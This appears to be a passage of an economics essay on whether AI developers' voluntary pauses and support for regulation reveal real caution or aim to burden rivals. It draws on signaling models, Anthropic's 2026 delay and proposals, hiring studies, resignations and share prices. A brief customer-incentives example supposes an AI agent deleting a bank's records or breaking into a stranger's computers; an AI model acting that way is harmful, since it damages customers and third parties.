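In his model, two companies can each use a dirty technology or a cleaner, more expensive one. One of them is better at clean production. Both know whether clean production is cheap or expensive, but the government doesn't. The government wants to require the clean technology only if it is cheap, and is initially too pessimistic to regulate without new information.

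The efficient company gains from the rule whether or not clean production is inexpensive, because the rule hurts its rival more. Its claim that clean production is inexpensive is therefore cheap talk, which gives a regulator no reason to believe it. Switching to the clean technology before any rule exists can convince the regulator, because the switch costs the company less when clean production really is inexpensive, which satisfies the single-crossing condition.

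In one of Denicolò's examples, clean production costs the efficient company either nothing or an eighth of the highest price any customer would pay. The rival's cost is higher by a quarter of that price. The table applies his formulas, scaled so that each company earns 100 when both use dirty production.

| Profit | Clean production is cheap | Clean production is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient company, if it alone is clean | 100 | 56 |
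| Efficient company, if a rule makes both clean | 156 | 127 |
| Rival, if a rule makes both clean | 25 | 14 |

When clean production is expensive, switching early costs the efficient company 44, but the resulting rule would earn it an extra 27 for each period as long as the first. Bluffing is profitable only if the time after the rule counts for more than about 1.65 times as much as the time before it. Otherwise, the company switches early only when clean production is cheap, and the government is right to respond with a rule.

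If the later period counts for 3.3 times as much as the earlier one, the company sometimes bluffs by switching even though clean production is expensive. In the equilibrium Denicolò considers more reasonable, the government then responds to a switch with a rule only half the time, so the company neither gains nor loses on average by bluffing. Suppose the government initially believes there is a 30 percent chance that clean production is cheap and will regulate only if that chance reaches 60 percent. A company with expensive clean production then switches about 29 percent of the time, and the overall chance that the government imposes a rule that makes society worse off is 10 percent.

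Neither company in Denicolò's model cares about the environment. Similarly, a careless AI developer that had found a cheap way to protect its AI models from theft might adopt it early in the hope that a regulator would force it on others. The regulator could be right that the rule was affordable but wrong to think the developer was careful. The regulator would also have to find out what the rule would cost other developers. The government in Denicolò's model knows how far behind the rival is, but a real regulator might not.

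Denicolò gives two examples of companies that supported stricter rules. In 1992 California adopted gasoline standards that the oil industry's association strongly opposed but Arco, the largest company, supported. Arco had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the state to base the standards on it. The industry became more concentrated afterwards, which suggests that Arco may have gained from its rivals' higher costs. DuPont broke with other makers of chlorofluorocarbons in the mid-1980s and lobbied for tighter limits on them. It held patents on substitutes and gained substantial market power when the limits came. However, chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer, so the limits were worth having whatever DuPont's motive was.

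### Restraint that keeps a law away

Companies may instead restrain themselves to prevent a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats political action as a kind of market entry. Consumers have to spend time and money to win a law, so companies can deter them from seeking one by improving their own conduct first. This works by making consumers better off, whereas companies usually deter competitors by making entry less profitable.

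Suppose the public could win a law that makes AI developers wait 12 weeks before each release. The law is worth 50 to the public and the campaign costs 20, so the public would gain 30. If developers voluntarily wait four weeks, which is worth 35 to the public, the law would add only 15 and the campaign would no longer be worthwhile. The public ends up with 35 instead of 30, and developers wait four weeks instead of 12. But if the campaign cost only 5, the public would still go ahead, so developers would have to wait longer than four weeks to prevent the law.

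This kind of restraint works because it leaves a law with less to achieve. A careless developer has the same reason to join in as a cautious one, so the restraint doesn't have to reveal anything about the developers. It may also stop if the threat of a law goes away.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on companies' releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Companies reduced their releases as membership increased. This supports the theory, but people who join conservation groups are also customers, employees and neighbors, so companies may have been responding to them rather than to the threat of regulation.

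It is also hard to tell whether a company is trying to prevent a law or preparing for it. Denicolò cites research by Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell on American laws about appliance efficiency and clean air. Companies had improved before the standards tightened, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the companies wanted to influence the standards or had only anticipated them.

Regulators can learn more from what a company says about the law afterwards. A company that held back to prevent a law would prefer that it never pass, while a company like Arco welcomes the law and may lobby for it.

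### Binding only the developers that sign

Regulators could also enforce the promises that developers choose to make. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. In its main example, a developer that skips precautions moves 1.5 times as fast but may lose everything in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is below about 33 percent, the developers are better off as a group when both skip precautions. Above about 78 percent, both tend to take precautions anyway. Between those levels, they would be better off if both took precautions, but competition pushes them to skip them.

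Punishing every shortcut helps when the risk of disaster is moderate, but it can suppress worthwhile risks when disaster is unlikely. Han and colleagues instead let developers promise to be safe and punish only those that break the promise. In much of the moderate range, the most successful developers make the promise, punish those that break it, and take precautions only if the other developer has promised too. A developer that refuses to promise gains no head start, since its rival will also skip precautions. When disaster is unlikely, most developers don't promise anything and take risks openly.

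The scheme depends on effective punishment. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat, some developers make the promise and then break it. Pledges with no penalty, such as the White House Accord, would presumably attract more developers who do this.

The model also includes only the developers' own gains and losses. In it, a disaster wipes out the winnings of the developer that took the risk and harms nobody else, which is why a 30 percent chance of disaster can look acceptable. A regulator that cared about harm to the public would want precautions at much lower probabilities, and couldn't safely treat developers' refusal to promise anything as a reason to leave them alone.

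### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture happens when a company or industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Sacks was claiming that Anthropic talked about danger to win rules that would help it commercially.

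Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that the two sides really disagreed about the technology. Even if they were sincere, they could still support rules that happen to favor their company. The commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti cites, agreed that Anthropic's employees were worried but still thought the company benefited from how it framed safety.

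Another reply is that a developer may want rules because they would restrain its rivals as well as itself. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when the same total resources are spread across more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

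AI companies may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they might as well try to win. If one company could convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, and everyone could be better off. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says companies may therefore support common rules, which reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company with this motive may not be public-spirited, but it isn't trying to hurt its rivals.

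However, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that reducing the number of companies can improve welfare. A rule that drives out competitors could therefore lower the risk of catastrophe and also enrich the companies that remain. Because a rule can be good even if a developer would profit from it, the rule's merits don't show that the developer is careful.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, made a similar charge against Amodei's November 2026 essay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argued that regulation aimed at laboratories with large legal teams would let the leading companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also objected that Amodei said nothing about how to keep regulators honest.

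The framework that Anthropic published in June partly addresses the first objection. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Most startups would be exempt. But the rules could burden a smaller company just as it became large enough to compete, and Denicolò gives an example in which a rule raises costs just enough to keep a new competitor out.

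The second objection leaves out Amodei's earlier proposals. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block models only for four kinds of risk. It also called for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, but did not explain in detail how that protection would work.

### Evidence that could tell the motives apart

A company that wants to burden its rivals should support rules that cost the rivals more than they cost the company. It may accept a considerable cost itself, as Denicolò's efficient company does, so supporting a rule that would hurt it doesn't prove good faith. Regulators have to compare the supporter's cost with its rivals'. If a rule would cost the supporter 30 and each rival 10, a wish to hurt rivals doesn't explain the support well.

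A developer's support for a law is also stronger evidence of caution if it makes the law more likely to pass. Suppose a law would cost a developer $100 million, but its support raises the chance of passage by only one percentage point. The expected cost of that support is $1 million, which a careless developer might pay for the good publicity. Support from a company that could decide the vote is much more informative because its expected cost is much higher.

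Spending on lobbying is harder to interpret. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic intended to put substantial money behind its proposals and described these as first steps "to signal our seriousness." The money may well show that Anthropic is serious about getting the rules, but a company that wanted to capture its regulator would spend on lobbying too.

The details of a proposal can reveal more than its general aim. For example, a company that mainly wanted protection might ask for preemption, in which a federal law stops states from passing stricter ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized OpenAI's proposed framework because it specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessors that the system would need. This doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted weak rules, since thresholds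 are harder to write than a clause about state law. But if Congress acted only on the finished parts, OpenAI would get its protection before it had to meet any demanding standard.

A regulator can also check whether a company's proposal would make its existing practices the legal standard, as Arco's did. A careful company has good reason to propose what it already does, because it knows those practices work, but so does a company that wants its rivals to bear the expense of catching up. The proposal is therefore more informative about the company's caution where it goes beyond what the company already does.

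### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay is a useful test because it combines proposals for a law with steps Anthropic took on its own, which he called a "demonstration of our belief" in the proposals. The law would apply to companies at or near the frontier. The table compares its five principles, as set out in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), with what Anthropic was already doing.

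| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic already did |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess a new frontier model when training, internal use and general release begin, and disclose serious incidents | Published risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Accept tests by the government or an approved third party, with official power to block training, internal use or release | Tested models before release, with help from outsiders |
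| Embedded evaluators | Give independent evaluators access close to an employee's | Had begun working with such evaluators |
| Waiting period | Wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if the regulator decides, before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation | Began a trial of a 14-day wait |
| Standards tied to capability | Meet the safety standard for a model's level of capability or face a block on training or deployment | Judged for itself when its next model could go ahead |

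Anthropic's support for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators is weak evidence of its motives, because it already does much of what these principles require. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that compulsory risk reports would constrain an unwilling company. He writes on thezvi that he doesn't know how to specify a report that xAI or Meta would find difficult to game. He adds that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI transparency law, and has a separate safety policy that it actually uses.

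It is more surprising for a company to support letting officials block its training. Anthropic currently decides for itself when its models are safe enough, and would lose that freedom under such a rule. If it had the most capable model, it might also be the first company to be blocked. A company that expected to influence the regulator would worry less about these risks.

Amodei also opposes broad preemption and doesn't want compliance with the law to shield companies from lawsuits. Both positions would expose Anthropic to more rules and lawsuits, so they count against the idea that it mainly wants protection. They don't completely rule out that it wants to burden rivals, because a large company can more easily afford to comply with many different state laws than a small one.

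The essay is hard to explain as an attempt to prevent legislation. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he published his proposals weeks before a new Congress was due to start. Other critics think the law he wants is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban could cost Anthropic far more than the five principles would, so Amodei's proposals aren't evidence that he would accept a loss of that size. But even apart from the cost, his worry about authoritarian states would lead him to oppose a ban.

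### Fourteen days and ninety days

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Gupta quotes him in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* as saying it would keep the cycle of AI improving AI from "accelerating out of control." Researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

A careful developer might prefer a short wait if it waits alone and a long one if the wait binds everybody. Anthropic could therefore believe in 60 days and still wait only 14, though a critic could say that it would wait the full 60 if it did. Suppose each day of waiting sets a developer back 1 unit through slower research, and another 2 through lost lead if its rivals don't wait. The first days are the most useful for studying a new model, so suppose each of the first 14 is worth more than 3 units to the developer,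 and each later day up to the 75th is worth between 1 and 3. The developer will then wait 14 days by itself and support a law that requires 75.

A developer that wanted to slow its rivals might also adopt a 14-day wait that did it little harm, cite this as proof that waiting is workable, and ask for a 90-day wait that would hurt other companies more. Regulators therefore can't tell from the gap between the two figures whether Anthropic is being cautious or trying to slow its rivals.

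Regulators could learn more by finding out which companies the rule would hurt most. The wait it requires should hurt a company more if it relies heavily on its newest models for research. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker, and METR found that AI had sped up the company's progress considerably. The rule could therefore hurt Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which would be good evidence that Anthropic isn't trying to burden them. But Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that his company was also seeing early signs of AI improving itself. Outsiders also don't have comparable figures for every developer.

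Anthropic's position on which models a legally required waiting period should cover would be better evidence of its motives than its support for a waiting period in general. If the wait applied only to models that advance the frontier, as in Anthropic's own trial, it would bind whichever company was ahead and help the others catch up. If it applied to any model much better than its developer's previous one, it would also slow companies that were trying to catch up, which would suit the leader.

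The 14-day trial gives regulators some information about how much a wait burdens a developer, but a company may be able to work around a two-week wait in ways that wouldn't work for three months. Anthropic could try a 60-day wait on one model and let an outside evaluator measure how much its research slowed down. This would show more clearly whether developers could manage under the proposed law, and it would also be a larger sacrifice while Anthropic's rivals carried on.

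## How recruits, customers and investors read voluntary restraint

Recruits, customers and investors can reward a developer for restraint more directly than regulators can. Recruits who believe a developer is careful may choose it over a rival or accept lower pay. Customers may trust its products more, and investors who expect either response may pay more for its shares.

These benefits make restraint more informative only if careless developers can't get them too. Suppose recruits' goodwill adds 20 to the reward of 60 in the running example. If a careless developer could also get the extra 20 by copying, it would copy any pause shorter than eight weeks, rather than any shorter than six. The careful developer would then need an eight-week pause to deter copying, which would leave it with 48. If only a careful developer could get the extra 20, a six-week pause would still deter copying and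 would leave the careful developer with 56.

Goodwill from recruits may be close to the second case, because employees eventually see how their employer behaves. If a careless developer saved only 5 before its new staff found out and left or demanded normal pay, the shortest convincing pause would be six and a half weeks. A jump in the share price is more like the first case, because a careless developer could sell new shares the week after it announced a pause, long before the buyers learned whether it was careless.

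Careful developers may also benefit more from hiring people who care about safety. *Corporate Social Responsibility and workers' motivation at the industry equilibrium* (Hiller and Raffin, 2018) models an industry in which companies can use responsible conduct to attract socially responsible workers and get more effort from them. A careless AI developer would gain less from safety-minded recruits because they might object to its plans, resign or talk to a regulator.

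### Experiments on hiring

In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) tested whether workers accept lower pay from a responsible employer. In her first experiment, she posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do small tasks. Some of the 434 American workers read about the company's donations to charity. All of them then stated the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute task. A random draw set the actual payment, so nobody could gain by overstating their price.

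Workers who had read about the donations asked for 14.0 cents on average, 11 percent less than the 15.8 cents the others asked for, but the difference was only marginally significant. The effect was much stronger among workers with perfect ratings. They normally asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, but reading about the donations removed most of that premium.

In the second experiment, 79 freelancers bid for data-entry work at a real start-up. Those who read that the company wanted to have a positive effect on the community and the environment bid $73.10 on average, compared with $130.59 for the others. A few very high bids account for part of the gap, which fell to about $33 after Burbano dropped the top and bottom 2 percent of bids and adjusted for differences between the bidders. The message also mentioned excellent service to consumers, so she could not attribute the whole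 effect to social responsibility.

Freelancers lowered their bids even though the start-up had only stated an intention. If AI researchers were as trusting, a careless developer could attract them with a statement on its website, and a careful one would not need to pause to attract them.

The workers may also have been rewarding signs that the employer would treat them well, rather than its concern for society. In the first experiment, 46 percent of those who read the message agreed that it was a sign of a trustworthy employer. Those who took it as a sign of good treatment asked for about 4 cents less than those who did not, although this is only a correlation. A company can treat its staff well and still be careless about risks to everyone else.

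*Corporate Social Responsibility as a Signal in the Labor Market* (Dadon, Villeval and Zultan, 2024) tested the idea that workers expect a responsible employer to support them if they run into trouble. The overall results did not support it. Men responded as predicted and women did not, but this difference came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation.

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List founded a data-services firm, advertised jobs in 12 American cities, and randomly varied both the wage and what they told more than 1,100 job seekers about the firm's social responsibility. Raising the wage from $11 to $15 an hour increased applications by about 32 percent, and advertising the firm as socially responsible increased them by about 24 percent.

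Hedblom and his coauthors then had the recruits enter data. Everyone saw the same mixture of messages on the job, however they had been recruited, so the economists could separate the effect of who had applied from the effect of the messages on people already hired. The recruits attracted by social responsibility were faster and more accurate. Using their model, the economists estimated that these recruits' work cost the firm about 25 percent less per unit.

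They estimate that a firm with more than 411 such workers would profit from spending $1 million a year on social responsibility, or about $2,400 per worker. A firm that cared only about profit would therefore spend the money too. If restraint attracted AI researchers this effectively, large developers would have a reason to practice it whether or not they were cautious, and outsiders would learn little from it about their caution.

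Corporate social responsibility programs can also make employees behave worse. List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 3,000 people and found that 20 percent more of them shirked when the employer introduced such a program. Further tests suggested that taking part in something good made some workers feel freer to misbehave.

### Hiring and retention at AI companies

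These results are hard to apply to AI researchers. Data-entry workers on short contracts know little about an employer beyond what it tells them, whereas a researcher can ask friends who work there. If a researcher on $1 million a year would also accept 11 percent less from a careful developer, the developer would save $110,000 a year, but nobody has tested whether researchers would. Some might even avoid a developer that pauses, because they want to train the most powerful models.

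Hiring figures are consistent with the idea that Anthropic's reputation attracts people. Fortune (2025) cites a 2025 report by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. OODA Loop reports that Amodei refused to match Meta's very high pay offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues. Employees who turned Meta down gave up a lot of money, though they may have expected Anthropic's shares to make up for it.

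Later data from another firm, Zeki, show Anthropic even further ahead. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers for each one it lost, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's figure fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic.

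But a fast-growing company has a high ratio of arrivals to departures even if its staff are no more loyal. Zeki puts annual growth in these jobs at 152 percent for Anthropic and 27 percent for DeepMind. If each company lost a tenth of its staff every year, Anthropic would hire about 16 people for each one who left and DeepMind fewer than 4. The ratios also vary widely by source. SignalFire's ratio for engineers at Anthropic, quoted by OODA Loop, was only 2.68.

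The people who left DeepMind gave reasons that had little to do with caution. Current and former employees told Nolan about large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research. Safety may still have influenced where people went next, but these data can't separate its effect from that of the shares.

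### What recruits tell the companies they turn down

Amodei describes how recruits can spread a responsible practice to rival companies. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for such a practice. When a candidate accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. He gives no figures or examples.

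Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries on thezvi that candidates may not mean what they say. Anyone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, so candidates may cite the practice to please their new employer, which would lead the rival to overestimate how much recruits care about it. Amodei reduces this pressure by making his request after the candidate has accepted, but the candidate still has to work at Anthropic afterwards.

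Candidates can say they joined Anthropic because of its voluntary restraint whether or not that is true, but a rival can check the claim against what they gave up. If someone turned down an extra $500,000 a year to join, something about the company was worth that much to them. If Anthropic made the better offer, they might have joined without the restraint.

An AI developer can copy a rival's voluntary restraint to win recruits without caring about risk. If every developer adopts the same restraint, risk may fall, but recruits can no longer use it to tell a careful employer from a careless one.

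### Employees as witnesses

Employees can see much that other audiences can't, including whether a training run has really stopped and whether managers listen to safety staff. When employees resign in protest, outsiders may learn some of what they know.

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought the companies were racing toward AI that could improve itself, and that researchers carried on despite the danger because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

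Coxon's resignation was itself a costly signal. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months and left with the shares. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could lose money by criticizing that company. This makes it likely that he meant what he said.

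It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's type. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he worried about what it would do under more pressure. The first statement is fairly credible testimony in Anthropic's favor, since it weakened his own case. But he had seen only four months of the company's work, mostly from one part of the company.

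Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger stayed and Coxon left even though they agreed about the risk, so an employee's decision to stay doesn't show that they think the company's work is safe. They may think it is dangerous and would be more dangerous if they left.

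A resignation is stronger evidence about a developer when the person leaving makes a specific complaint that others can check. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, complained that the company had not given his team the resources it had promised, something he had seen directly.

The number of safety resignations can be a misleading measure of a developer's caution, because careful developers probably hire more people who would resign over safety. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each have 100 employees, and a serious safety dispute would lead 30 to quit at the careful developer and 5 at the careless one. If such a dispute happens in 10 percent of years at the careful developer and 40 percent at the careless one, the careful developer loses an average of three people a year and the careless one two.

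Unvested shares also delay departures. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, did so after years of work and presumably after receiving their shares. A company that has just hired many people may therefore have few resignations for a while even if the new staff are unhappy.

Anthropic has also lost the trust of some people outside the company who care a lot about caution. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with it in the months before its November delay. More than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered at its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. If potential recruits share this view, a six-week delay may not improve their opinion of the company much.

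### Customers and lost contracts

Customers can learn from experience whether an AI product does what they ask, but they can less easily learn how much the developer would give up to protect other people. *Signaling Corporate Social Responsibility* (2015) discusses the same problem with ordinary consumer goods, where buyers can't see whether a producer behaved responsibly and may have to rely on a label, usually from a certifier.

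Customers are better at rewarding caution that protects them than caution that protects other people. A bank whose AI agent deletes its records will change suppliers, so a careless developer can't keep the bank's trust for long by pausing once. But if the agent breaks into a stranger's computers, the bank may never find out. The prospect of repeat business encourages even a developer that cares only about profit to protect its customers' interests.

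Refusing a contract can be good evidence of a developer's caution. Suppose a customer offers a contract worth 50 if the developer removes a limit on how the customer may use its model. Keeping the limit is worth 30 to a careful developer, so it loses only 20 overall by refusing, while a careless developer loses the full 50. If recruits, investors and other customers reward a refusal with benefits worth 40, only the careful developer gains by refusing, and the careless one signs.

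A developer would also find it hard to invent such a refusal, because the customer knows what offer it made. The two sides might still disagree about the reason. Perhaps they could not agree on a price, or the developer feared that its employees would resign or other customers would object, and either would worry a careless developer too.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead to follow its mission, but he does not say how much in total. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term. He says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has no real choice.

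### Anthropic's shares on November 30

Investors seemed to welcome Anthropic's announcement that it had delayed pretraining. According to WPXI, the shares opened about 7 percent higher on November 30, 2026, and closed up 15.9 percent, at $106.45. Tech Trenches concludes that the market did not treat the six-week delay as a cost, but acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the rise was due to Amodei's essay.

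Index funds are one reason for doubt, because they have to hold the shares in a particular index. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*, cites an estimate that index funds across several indexes would buy more than $19 billion of the shares in the first month. Another estimate put these purchases at 29 percent of the shares sold in the public offering.

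MSCI had announced the addition 11 days earlier, so some of the effect was probably already in the price. But index funds tend to buy close to when the index changes, so the 7 percent rise at the open is a better guide to the reaction to the essay than the 15.9 percent rise at the close.

Even the 7 percent is hard to interpret, because the shares were already moving a lot. On November 24, they fell below their issue price of $83 during a sell-off of technology shares. On Friday, November 27, the last trading day before the essay, they gained about 11 percent and closed at $91.88. *Anthropic-Aktie im Fokus* (2026) reports that they stood at $85.90 before the market opened that day, up 3.75 percent, which implies a previous close of about $82.80. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed rumors over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption.

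Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its October prospectus, so investors who read it could have allowed for the lost time before they bought shares. On November 30 they learned more about the length of the delay, the staff transfers and the rules Amodei wanted.

A share price reflects both the losses and the gains that investors expect from a delay, along with all other news. Suppose investors expected the delay to reduce Anthropic's value by 4 percent, or more than $60 billion, greater trust to add 5 percent, and index funds and other news to add 15 percent. The shares would rise by about 16 percent even though the delay was very expensive. Investors might also have taken the six-week wait as a sign of a comfortable lead rather than of caution.

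If the delay did make Anthropic more valuable, it would be weaker evidence of caution, because a careless developer would also have wanted to delay. In the running example, a developer that pauses for six weeks loses 60 in sales and market position and gains 60 in return. A careful developer also values the lower risk, but shareholders who care only about profit do not, so a six-week pause shouldn't change the share price and a longer one should lower it.

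If Anthropic did not expect its shares to rise, its decision could still be good evidence of caution. But other developers have now seen a company announce a delay and finish the day worth 15.9 percent more. If careless developers think the delay caused the rise, they will be more willing to announce delays of their own.
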